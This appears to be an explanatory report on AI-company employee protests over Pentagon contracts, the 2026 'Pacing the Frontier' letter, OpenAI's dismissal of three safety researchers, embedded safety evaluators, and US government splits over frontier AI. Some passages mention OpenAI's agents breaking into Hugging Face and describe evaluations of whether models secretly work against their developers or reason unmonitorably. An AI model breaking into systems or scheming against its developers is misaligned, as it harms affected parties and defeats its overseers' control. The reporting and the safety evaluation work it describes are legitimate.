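The signers could claim part of the credit for this change, but The Decoder reported that customers were also canceling their accounts and switching to Anthropic. The new wording did not change the weapons terms. One critic told Fortune (2026) that the government could still change the policies that define what is lawful. OpenAI replied that its contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood when it signed.

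Google held out for two more months. Turner, then a research scientist at DeepMind, spent that time trying to stop a deal. He reasoned that losing Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who co-led the work on its Gemini models, would hurt the company far more than losing 100 ordinary research engineers. About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to resist. Dean publicly signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, which added to the Pentagon's doubts about Google. Turner does not think Dean ever threatened to leave.

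Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for a review body that would advise Google on its military contracts. Hassabis asked two senior policy staff to evaluate it. Turner says they never told him what they thought, and that their subordinates told him to expect an answer in months.

On April 27, 2026, Bloomberg reported that hundreds of Google AI researchers had written to the company's CEO, Sundar Pichai, urging him to refuse classified military AI work (*Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work*, 2026). At 4 p.m. that day, Google signed a deal allowing its AI to be used in such work, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

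Google's contract allows any lawful use of Gemini on classified networks. It states that Gemini "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts interviewed in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) thought this wording did not bind the Pentagon. One of them, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, concluded that Google would have to remove any technical safeguard that interfered with a lawful use. OpenAI's terms looked stricter, but Bullock noted that OpenAI had published a smaller part of its contract and that the rest might undermine those terms.

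Several people then resigned:

- Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, left in March. According to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026), she was concerned about how the company had moved forward with the deal.
- René Mayrhofer, a director at Google, left in June. He complained in *A Google Director Quit Over the Company’s Pentagon AI Deal* (2026) that such matters were "just being decided by top-level management".
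- Turner left Google after the deal and published his account in July.
- Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher, left in October. He objected that Google seemed to have no power to veto what the Pentagon did with its AI.
- Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer, also left in October. She had stopped working the day after Google announced the deal, using sick leave and vacation, as Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reported.

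### DeepMind's gag clause and its union

Liguori's contract barred her from criticizing Google for the rest of her life, but she did so in a BBC interview, which Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) reproduces at length. Her British colleagues checked their own contracts, found similar clauses, and discussed them in an internal group that dozens of people joined. One told the Washington Post that even an unenforceable clause was there "to basically intimidate people" (Wilkins, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, 2026).

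Google responded much as OpenAI had in 2024. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), an executive told staff that the company did not enforce the clause against former employees, and new contracts no longer extend the ban beyond employment. Employees wanted Google to change the old contracts too, because an executive's assurance is easy to withdraw. Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026), a newsletter article sympathetic to the staff, reports that the company was considering this by December.

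DeepMind's London employees have also been trying to form a union since shortly after the Pentagon deal. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reported that two unions applied on November 12 to the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body that can order a ballot. About 1,000 employees would be eligible according to that report, or 1,200 according to Steinhorn.

The organizers want the right to refuse work on ethical grounds, for instance on technology that would let an army automate killing. Management replies that a union may negotiate only over matters such as hours and holidays. British law mostly supports management. An employer that the committee orders to recognize a union must bargain over pay, hours and holidays, but can decline to discuss anything else. The union could still use the threat of a strike to seek a broader agreement. If Google wrote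 a right of refusal into employment contracts, staff could enforce it, and it would still apply after any one organizer left.

### Which demands succeeded?

The shares in the table assume that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had about 85,000 employees in 2018. The 2026 shares are based on Axios' figures of nearly 200,000 employees at Alphabet and fewer than 10,000 at OpenAI.

| Demand | Share of staff who signed | What they could withhold | Result |
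|---|---|---|---|
| Leave Project Maven and renounce work on weapons (Google, 2018) | About 5% | Scarce AI skills, and a security feature | Concession. Google never returned to the contract, but it withdrew the pledge in 2025. |
| Let former employees criticize the company (OpenAI, 2024) | No petition | A signature | Procedural right, apparently lasting |
| Promise four protections for warnings (several companies, 2024) | Well under 1% of OpenAI's staff | Almost nothing | Some concessions from companies, and a procedural right in California for safety staff |
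| Refuse the Pentagon's terms (OpenAI, 2026) | About 1% | Their work, though few threatened to stop | Concession on surveillance, still in the published terms |
| Refuse the Pentagon's terms (Google, February and April 2026) | 0.3% to 0.5% | Their work, though few threatened to stop | A possible delay, but no binding limits |
| End the lifetime ban on criticism (DeepMind, 2026) | No petition | Their silence, and perhaps their union votes | Concession for new hires; old contracts under review |

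None of these protests drew a share of staff close to the 97 percent at OpenAI who signed the 2023 letter supporting Altman. The 2026 percentages understate support, because most of Alphabet's employees do not build AI and some did not know about the letter. Still, a company can ignore a petition from 1 percent of its staff unless the signers are unusually hard to replace.

Whether employees get what they demand seems to depend more on what it would cost the company than on how specific the demand is. The February letter was quite specific, and it mostly failed. Suppose a company expects a protest to drive away 50 engineers, at a cost of $2 million each in delays and recruitment. Its leaders would give up a $9 million contract to avoid losing $100 million, whatever they thought of the argument. But they would accept that loss rather than risk a government ban that could cost billions. In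 2026 Google's leaders had just watched the Pentagon label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for refusing the same terms, so a demand much like the one they had granted in 2018 had become far more expensive to grant.

Employees' demands can limit leaders' power as well as cost money. Turner's review body would have cost little to run. It could have delayed a contract by no more than ten days, two of its seven seats went to the cloud division that sold the contracts, and the leaders could have overruled it. But an annual report to all AI staff would have disclosed each time they did, which would have made it harder to sign military deals quietly. Even so, the proposal failed. By contrast, OpenAI's leaders kept all their power over the company's products when they let former employees speak.

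There is little evidence on whether demands for a say in decisions failed more often, because employees have seldom made them. The 13 signers of 2024 asked to be heard, and Turner proposed a body that could only advise. The DeepMind union comes closest to demanding a say, but even a right to refuse a project would let each engineer decide only about her own work, not about what the company sells. None of them asked for a binding vote on a contract or a release.

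Google's employees had also lost leverage since 2018. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told Beatrice Nolan that layoffs had weakened tech workers and that their employers now hoped to replace some of them with AI. Google had also closed many of the internal mailing lists and the internal social network that the Maven organizers had used, and it could point out that OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms. But Steinhorn's sources believe that DeepMind's London researchers still have plenty of leverage because the company struggles to replace them. Both views may be right, since a few researchers can be much harder to replace than thousands of other engineers.

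### Does resigning help?

Kokotajlo left OpenAI because he no longer trusted it to handle AGI responsibly, and Liguori left Google over its military work. They did not change what they had resigned over, but they got their companies to loosen the rules on what employees may say by revealing, as they left, contracts that were embarrassing to defend.

The other resignations over the Pentagon deals also came after the companies had signed. By then, a company could satisfy the person leaving only by backing out of an agreement with the US military. A threat to resign before the signing would have been more useful, but only from someone the leaders badly wanted to keep. Dean left Google in August, more than three months after the deal. Turner reports that Pichai tried to persuade him to stay, which suggests that Google's leaders would have taken a threat from him in March seriously. There is no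 public evidence that he made one or that he left because of the deal.

Departures also remove critics, as Hirschman warned, which makes the next protest harder to organize. Google lost the man who had gathered 250 signatures for the petition to Dean, and the DeepMind union lost Liguori, who had been part of the campaign. A current DeepMind employee told the BBC that people early in their careers could replace those who leave, and that "it could be a changing of the guard". At OpenAI the leaders dissolved the teams, so nobody inherited the job of making the same objections.

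Staying may not be better than leaving. Hassabis and Dean had signed a 2018 pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons, and both were still at Google when it accepted terms that set no binding limit on them. Turner concludes that a "seat at the table" achieved nothing, though he acknowledges that Hassabis may have prevented something worse. An employee who stays can still refuse the next request, but that matters only if she is prepared to refuse and the leaders believe she would.

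### The protests nobody hears about

These cases are a poor sample because all of them became public. An employee who persuades her managers to drop a project has no reason to write an open letter. In February 2026, for example, Google pulled out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*, the news came out only in April, on the same day as the larger deal. Nobody has said publicly who raised the objection or whether staff pressure contributed. If similar reviews often stop projects, counting only public petitions understates employees' influence.

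Failed attempts also go missing from the record. Turner mentions in passing that Google had already ignored a large petition about its contracts with immigration agencies. Smaller defeats, such as a safety researcher being refused another month of testing, may leave no record outside the company. Non-disparagement agreements hide these cases in particular, because the people who lost an argument and then left are the ones who signed them. The OpenAI staff who left before May 2024 could not safely describe their defeats until the company released them from those agreements.

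It is hard to say which kind of case is more often hidden, so the table can't be used to calculate a success rate. California may soon provide slightly better evidence. From 2027, its attorney general must publish an annual, anonymized summary of reports from protected employees at AI companies.

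## What did the 2026 call to pace AI, and the dismissals after it, reveal?

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help develop ways of slowing AI down. It demanded nothing from the companies, and several of their leaders signed it too. Over the next ten weeks, one signer resigned from Anthropic in protest and OpenAI dismissed three others.

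### What the statement requested

The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Mowshowitz reproduced the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signers warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people could understand or control it. Because each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, they asked the US government to back an international effort to build "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

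The statement did not call for an immediate slowdown. It also left open what would justify a slowdown, who would order one, and whether the public would have any say. Mowshowitz admired this restraint because people could sign whether or not they believed it was time to slow down.

### Who signed

Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organize the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The statement had 1,134 signatures on the first day and 1,324 by August 2, when Willison (2026) described it in *Open letters about AI development*. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and four of his co-founders. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed, as did his counterpart at Meta, Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. Ilya Sutskever,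 who voted to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023 and now runs his own company, also signed.

AI researcher Andrew Trask made a rough estimate, which Mowshowitz quoted, of how much of each company's staff had signed by the first evening.

| Company | Signers | Employees according to LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

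LinkedIn counts people who list a company on their profile, so its totals may include contractors and former employees. The Google share is the least reliable because some of the signers worked in other parts of Google, such as its cloud business, while the total of about 10,000 is far too small to include those parts. DeepMind's own share was therefore probably lower.

The number of OpenAI signers later reached 394, or 3.8 percent of the same total, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the letter Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote after OpenAI dismissed them. By comparison, 747 employees, 97 percent of a much smaller staff, signed the 2023 letter demanding Altman's return. Senior executives signed both the 2026 statement and the 2023 letter, so their approval can't explain the difference. Employees in 2023 could have lost their company and a lucrative share sale within days,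 while an employee who ignored the 2026 statement lost nothing. The 2023 signers also threatened to leave, whereas the 2026 signers did not threaten to withhold anything.

Leaders' approval may not attract many signers anyway. In February, 573 Google employees signed the letter against the Pentagon's terms within a few days, nearly three times the number who signed the July statement on its first day, although Google's leaders later accepted similar terms.

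Some signers wanted to add to the statement's public support without being named. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list made on the first day, includes 267 anonymous signers, nearly a quarter of the total. Many of them worked at Anthropic, whose chief executive had signed under his own name, so fear of their employer is unlikely to fully explain their anonymity.

### Was it a split, a joint restraint or public relations?

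Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, so it does not show a split at either company. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), so the staff had not forced it on him.

Meta came closer to a split. On the day its chief scientist, Zhao, signed the call, Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival labs' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", as The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported. He also said that controlling AI tightly would mean "abandoning our values". But nothing suggests that Zhao tried to change Meta's policy, and Zuckerberg has enough votes to ignore anyone who does.

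The statement makes more sense as a wish among rivals to be restrained together. Axios compared the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by racing even though both would be better off if neither did. Suppose a company gets 4 if it races while its rival slows down, 3 if both slow down, 2 if both race, and 1 if it slows down alone. Each company does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get 2. If an authority could slow them both, each would get 3. Leaders in this position may sincerely want a limit on their own power if it also binds their rivals.

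Whether a restraint of this kind gives outsiders any power depends on who controls the authority. An elected government or an independent international body could overrule the companies, but a committee of the companies' own experts might only save them from a costly race and keep new competitors out.

The signers disagreed about how to pace AI. In the 70 public comments that akrolsmir copied, OpenAI's Jason Wolfe wanted democratic processes to decide the pace of progress, and Anthropic's Francesca Surraco called for binding regulation. Both sound like softliners. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. His colleague Luke Drago warned that many pause proposals would put AI in the hands of a few people, and signed hoping to find a better proposal.

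Some critics suspected that the call was a public relations move. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive quoted in The Next Web, wrote of the companies' leaders, "They could just stop." Others thought that established companies wanted rules that would shut out newcomers. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to go public, so they had an interest in looking responsible. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026) replied that he had signed because he agreed with the statement, and that everyone he knew who had signed it was sincere.

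A company can be self-interested even if its employees are sincere, and Sinofsky had a point. OpenAI paused some training by itself after the Hugging Face break-in, so a short pause did not require a treaty. But Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that OpenAI began training a much more powerful model on August 28. Its endorsement could still have been sincere, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would keep racing until a rule stopped everyone. A better test of sincerity would be whether the companies accepted a binding rule that also covered their rivals.

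Economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies slowed down. The statement's answer was an international effort, but it did not say how to persuade China to join or check its compliance. Some experts favor an agreement like those on nuclear weapons, with verification and limits on both sides (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

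Other critics thought the statement was too weak. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, went through it clause by clause. Mowshowitz quoted his complaint that calling a better future only "not guaranteed" in the opening line hides a disagreement among experts over whether AI is somewhat likely or almost certain to destroy civilization. Soares argued that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge's safety, the authorities would close it at once. He welcomed the admission that society might need to buy time, but doubted that security measures or oversight would work against AI that was rapidly improving itself.

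Mowshowitz thought this criticism was partly too harsh, because fewer people would have signed a blunter statement. But a statement vague enough for chief executives to sign without changing anything gives their employees no standard to hold them to.

### What the government did

Altman had his own access to the government. mtslive reported in *7/28* that he planned to meet two cabinet secretaries and a senator that week, and that the White House was already working on a framework for testing models before release. This makes it hard to attribute what the government did next to the statement.

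On September 29, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The companies promised to monitor their models, control them better and hire independent auditors. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, concluded that the United States would keep letting AI companies regulate themselves.

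The accord had no deadlines until December, when the White House published some that it had agreed with the companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, listed them:

- By December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a plan for technical controls.
- By January 31, 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have an independent committee of its board review compliance.

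The commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. They may make each company more careful, but they provide no way to slow several companies at once, and they do not apply to anyone outside the United States. There is no public sign that the administration has backed the international effort the signers requested.

### A resignation at Anthropic

Jacob Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He had signed the July statement, and on September 7 he announced that he was leaving Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He thought OpenAI's staff had not understood how much was at stake. He believed Anthropic's staff did understand, but were trying to build superintelligence first because they trusted themselves more than their competitors.

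Coxon's resignation differed from earlier ones because people who still worked at Anthropic publicly supported him. Nolan reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Hubinger added that the company had no plan yet for keeping superintelligence under control. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are."

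If Marks is right, revealing employees' private fears is unlikely to start a revolt at Anthropic. There was little preference falsification to expose, because Hubinger and Marks said openly what their chief executive had already said in milder terms. Anthropic's leaders and critics seem to agree that the danger is serious but disagree about whether a careful company should take part in the race. A leader who believes that less careful rivals will win can treat each new warning as another reason to stay ahead.

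Amodei published an essay on September 12 urging the industry to slow down together. Coxon's resignation five days earlier may have added to the pressure on him, but Amodei had already signed the July statement, and Anthropic had called in June for a coordinated way to pause.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers over claims that they had shared confidential information with an outside safety organization (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct*, 2026). The three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, had signed the July statement, and they say Wang coined the term "pacing". A week after the report, they published a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other groups concerned with safety or the company's mission.

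The letter defended each of them separately:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator, while it investigated the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI was still developing its rules for such an investigation, and he had tried to follow them as they stood.
- Balesni was working with other companies on a commitment to keep models monitorable, so that people could still check a model's reasoning for signs of misbehavior. Board members and senior executives knew about this work. He had consulted his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
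- Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She asked the IT department to end her access when she no longer needed it, but it failed to do so. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

Korbak and colleagues also denied leaking a story about new AI designs that would be harder to monitor. They said the story had undermined their own efforts to limit such designs.

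OpenAI responded on October 9 that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It called this a "significant breach of trust" and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. But it did not say which policies they had broken or what information was involved. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR but had given him no details. Balesni believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

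The researchers accept that Korbak and Balesni worked closely with outsiders and that Wang opened the message, but they say that they had permission or that the rules were unclear. OpenAI says that the rules were clear. The policies in force at the time, and any messages in which managers approved the work, could help settle the dispute, but neither side has published them. The researchers gave much more detail than OpenAI, though they had their reputations to defend. OpenAI may have said little to protect the researchers' privacy, or because the details would have embarrassed the company.

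Signing the July statement is unlikely to have been the reason for the dismissals, since nearly 400 colleagues also signed it. For Korbak and Balesni, contact with outsiders is a more plausible reason. OpenAI's leaders may have seen those contacts as an appeal for outside support, which Przeworski considered a sign that a regime was beginning to crack. But both men were doing work that OpenAI had assigned or knew about. Their case therefore looks less like a revolt than a disagreement over how much the company's representatives could tell the outsiders they had to deal with.

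California's whistleblower law might not have helped them, because it does not cover reports to an outside evaluator such as METR. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee also has no published power over dismissals.

Whatever OpenAI intended, the dismissals may discourage other employees from speaking up. Korbak and coauthors wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak and work as they used to. No independent survey confirms this, but the fear would be reasonable, because an employee who can't tell which rule the three broke has to avoid anything that might resemble what they did. In Granovetter's model, a little extra caution can stop a protest from spreading.

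### Did OpenAI give evaluators the access it promised?

The dismissed researchers urged OpenAI to keep a promise Altman made on September 12. After Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, Altman said OpenAI would give them "employee-like access" too. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR or to limit what evaluators could see.

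OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named four organizations. The table combines its plans with the evaluators' own terms, which come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main terms |
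|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models might secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, and two public reports |
| METR | Misbehavior during OpenAI's largest run of training by trial and error | METR sets its own priorities, but only within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behavior | Six weeks on site |
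| Goodfire | What happens inside models as they train | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

OpenAI kept working with METR, so one of the researchers' fears was wrong. It also agreed to some valuable terms with Apollo. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from a report, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavorable. Apollo may explain publicly how any cuts affect its conclusions.

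But an employee would not call this employee-like access. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an employee who is not on an approved list can't have a substantive conversation with Apollo's team unless Apollo first involves OpenAI. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

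These limits matter because employees often know what to look for. A researcher who thinks a test is misleading could point an evaluator to the right records, but she is less likely to if her employer will hear about the conversation. The dismissals may have made such limits more effective, since the last employee to work closely with METR lost his job.

OpenAI told NPR that the industry had no standards for this kind of evaluation, that evaluators could ask to speak to other employees, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible evaluators, but concluded that it had not met the promise. The published terms support his conclusion. By early December OpenAI had delivered a useful part of what Altman promised, but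 had not given evaluators the freedom to talk to employees without the company's involvement.

### Can insiders at rival companies work together?

Insiders who want to slow AI down need allies at other companies, because a company that slows down alone may fall behind. US antitrust law makes such alliances risky because it generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, even for a good reason.

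On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They claimed that the companies had agreed to slow development, which would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Most of the alleged coordination took place on September 12, when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei's essay. The plaintiffs also cited the July statement as a sign that the coordination had begun earlier.

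The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). This makes the July statement a weak basis for a claim, since it was a request to the government, and US law usually protects such requests even when competitors make them together. Even so, lawyers may advise executives against signing similar statements in the future.

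Employees may also face tighter limits on contact with competitors, because a company that has just been sued over an alleged agreement has reason to restrict it. Balesni's attempt to get several companies to keep their models monitorable depended on such contact. OpenAI dismissed him about two weeks after the suit, though no public evidence connects the two events.

The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also raised a fair objection to leaving the matter to company leaders, warning against letting "private self-serving agreements" control AI safety. If four chief executives privately agreed to slow down, each would give up some freedom, but the public could not enforce the agreement or object to its terms. Amodei had asked the government to mediate talks between the companies, "or at least enable" them. Government involvement would lower the legal risk, but officials could then decide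 which insiders could cooperate and on what.

### How much control moved?

| Event | Place on the scale | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier", July | No effect so far | The government has not publicly backed the international effort it requested. |
| White House accord, September | Concession | The companies made voluntary promises. Nothing shows that the July statement caused them. |
| Coxon's resignation, September | No clear effect | Amodei called for a joint slowdown days later, but he had already supported the idea. |
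| The dismissed researchers' letter, October | No clear effect | OpenAI kept METR, but did not give evaluators the access that the researchers wanted. |
| Outside evaluators at OpenAI, November | Concession, with a temporary procedural right | The evaluators have agreed rights to publish, but OpenAI chose them and set limits on their work. |

The dismissals may have reduced the freedom of OpenAI's safety staff, and the scale has no step for such a loss. If the researchers are right, staff used to speak freely with outside experts because everyone accepted the practice, not because a contract allowed it. O'Donnell and Schmitter observed that habit can protect a freedom, but the people who relied on this habit had no written protection when the company decided they had gone too far.

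Apollo at least has a written right to describe OpenAI's restrictions. Its team is due to stay for four months, after which OpenAI can decide whether to invite it back.

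## Where is the US government divided over frontier AI, and who would share power?

The AI employees who signed the July statement hoped the US government would help restrain their companies. But in 2026 the government was divided too. Officials fought over who could use the strongest models, who should test them before release, and whether to regulate developers at all. Hardly any proposed giving Congress, the courts, other countries or the public a larger say.

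Court papers and presidential orders show what the government did. Most reports about who wanted what rely on anonymous officials, often talking about their rivals, so the motives below are less certain than the events.

### The Pentagon turns on Anthropic

Anthropic was on good terms with the Pentagon until late 2025. It had passed 18 months of vetting for top-secret work and won an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Its terms forbade the Pentagon to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

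That fall the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On February 24, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the Pentagon. He said that if Anthropic did not give in within three days, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would treat it as a danger to national security. Alternatively, he might treat the company as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

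Anthropic refused, and hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI publicly supported it. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company, including non-military business.

Anthropic sued, and on August 27 Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for its speech and had given it no chance to respond first. The Pentagon could choose any supplier, but its only justification for the penalties was a four-page memo that it wrote after two of the three actions. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would probably appeal, and that a separate designation under another law was still before an appeals court in Washington. That court had declined to suspend the designation in April, according to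 Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

Neither side in this dispute offered the public any power. Hegseth had a reasonable argument that a private company should not decide how an elected government fights. Anthropic agreed that military decisions belonged to the Pentagon, but thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. Congress could update the law, yet both sides tried to settle the matter in a contract. George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) notes that contracts between the Pentagon and technology companies, rather than laws and regulations, increasingly set the rules for military AI.

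Lin's ruling gives suppliers a protected way to object, so it counts as a procedural right on the scale, but the Pentagon still decides how to use the AI it buys.

### The NSA keeps using Mythos

In April, Anthropic gave about 40 organizations access to Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company considered a wider release too dangerous. Two anonymous sources told Axios that the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, was using it. Reuters could not immediately verify this (*National Security Agency is using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports*, 2026).

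Stronger evidence came in August from a New York Times article, *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). Senior NSA officials had argued that without Mythos it would be much harder for them to find and fix weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems. A recently departed official said that shutting it off would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament".

The NSA may not have been defying anyone, because a judge had already blocked Trump's wider ban and the Times found that the NSA still had permission to use Anthropic's products. In mid-July the Air Force told contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons and control software by September 1, but within a month they learned that they could ignore this instruction for now.

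Civilian officials wanted Mythos too. In April, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury secretary Scott Bessent met Amodei while the Pentagon was still fighting his company in court. One official told Axios that every agency except the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic.

These officials disagreed with Hegseth about a supplier. Nothing suggests that they objected to his demand for unrestricted use, so the dispute was over policy, not over sharing power. But a judge can use a division among officials even if none of them wants to share power. Judge Lin cited the government's continuing talks with Anthropic about Mythos as a sign that officials did not really fear sabotage, which helped the company in court.

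### Who should test new models?

Mythos also set off a contest over who should examine such models before their release. The Commerce Department already had a small testing center, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which worked by agreement with developers. On May 5 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. Days later, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*, staff had to take the announcement off the government's website and never learned why.

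National security officials thought intelligence agencies should evaluate any model capable of serious hacking. The Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, proposed a large testing center under the director of national intelligence, who coordinates the intelligence agencies. Commerce officials replied that companies would be less willing to cooperate with intelligence agencies, and that other countries would see the tests as a weapon. A third group, close to the technology industry, argued that any regulation might make the United States lose its lead.

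Both agencies had reasonable arguments. Intelligence agencies know more about classified networks and foreign hackers, while a civilian center can more easily publish its results and work with scientists abroad. But each agency was also protecting its own authority, and the Commerce officials worried mainly about keeping the companies' trust rather than the public's.

Even officials who wanted to act disagreed with each other. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reported that Bessent thought Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was responding too slowly to the danger Mythos posed to banks and infrastructure. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved.

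### The order Trump canceled, and the one he signed

On May 21 Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI a few hours before the ceremony, saying the order might weaken America's lead. Descriptions of the order differ. According to The Next Web, the draft would have set up safety tests before release, given the Commerce Department's center a formal mandate and required developers to report to the government. In *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026), TechCentral.ie's summary of reporting by Politico, an official stressed that the system was voluntary but said all the companies had promised to comply.

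Anonymous officials described three camps to Politico. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI czar, wanted light regulation. Hegseth and his deputy Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, wanted tighter restrictions on models like Mythos. Wiles and Bessent, in the middle, wanted companies to volunteer early access to their new models. Sacks stopped the order by phoning the president. An official quoted by The Daily Beast said he had supported the group's work until then.

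OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had commented on the order and told officials which wording they would not accept. The government asked their representatives to sign nondisclosure agreements, kept the final draft confidential, and skipped the usual review by other agencies. A few companies therefore knew more about the government's plans than some of the officials who would have had to carry them out, and far more than the public. The public might have asked for something stricter, since Fortune (2026) reported a poll in which 87 percent favored letting the government block models that threaten national security.

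Trump signed a different order on June 2, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Its main provisions on new models were:

- Developers can choose to give the government access to a powerful model up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
- The director of the NSA decides which models are powerful enough to count, using classified tests of their hacking ability.
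- The Treasury, the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security design the system. Commerce only advises them.
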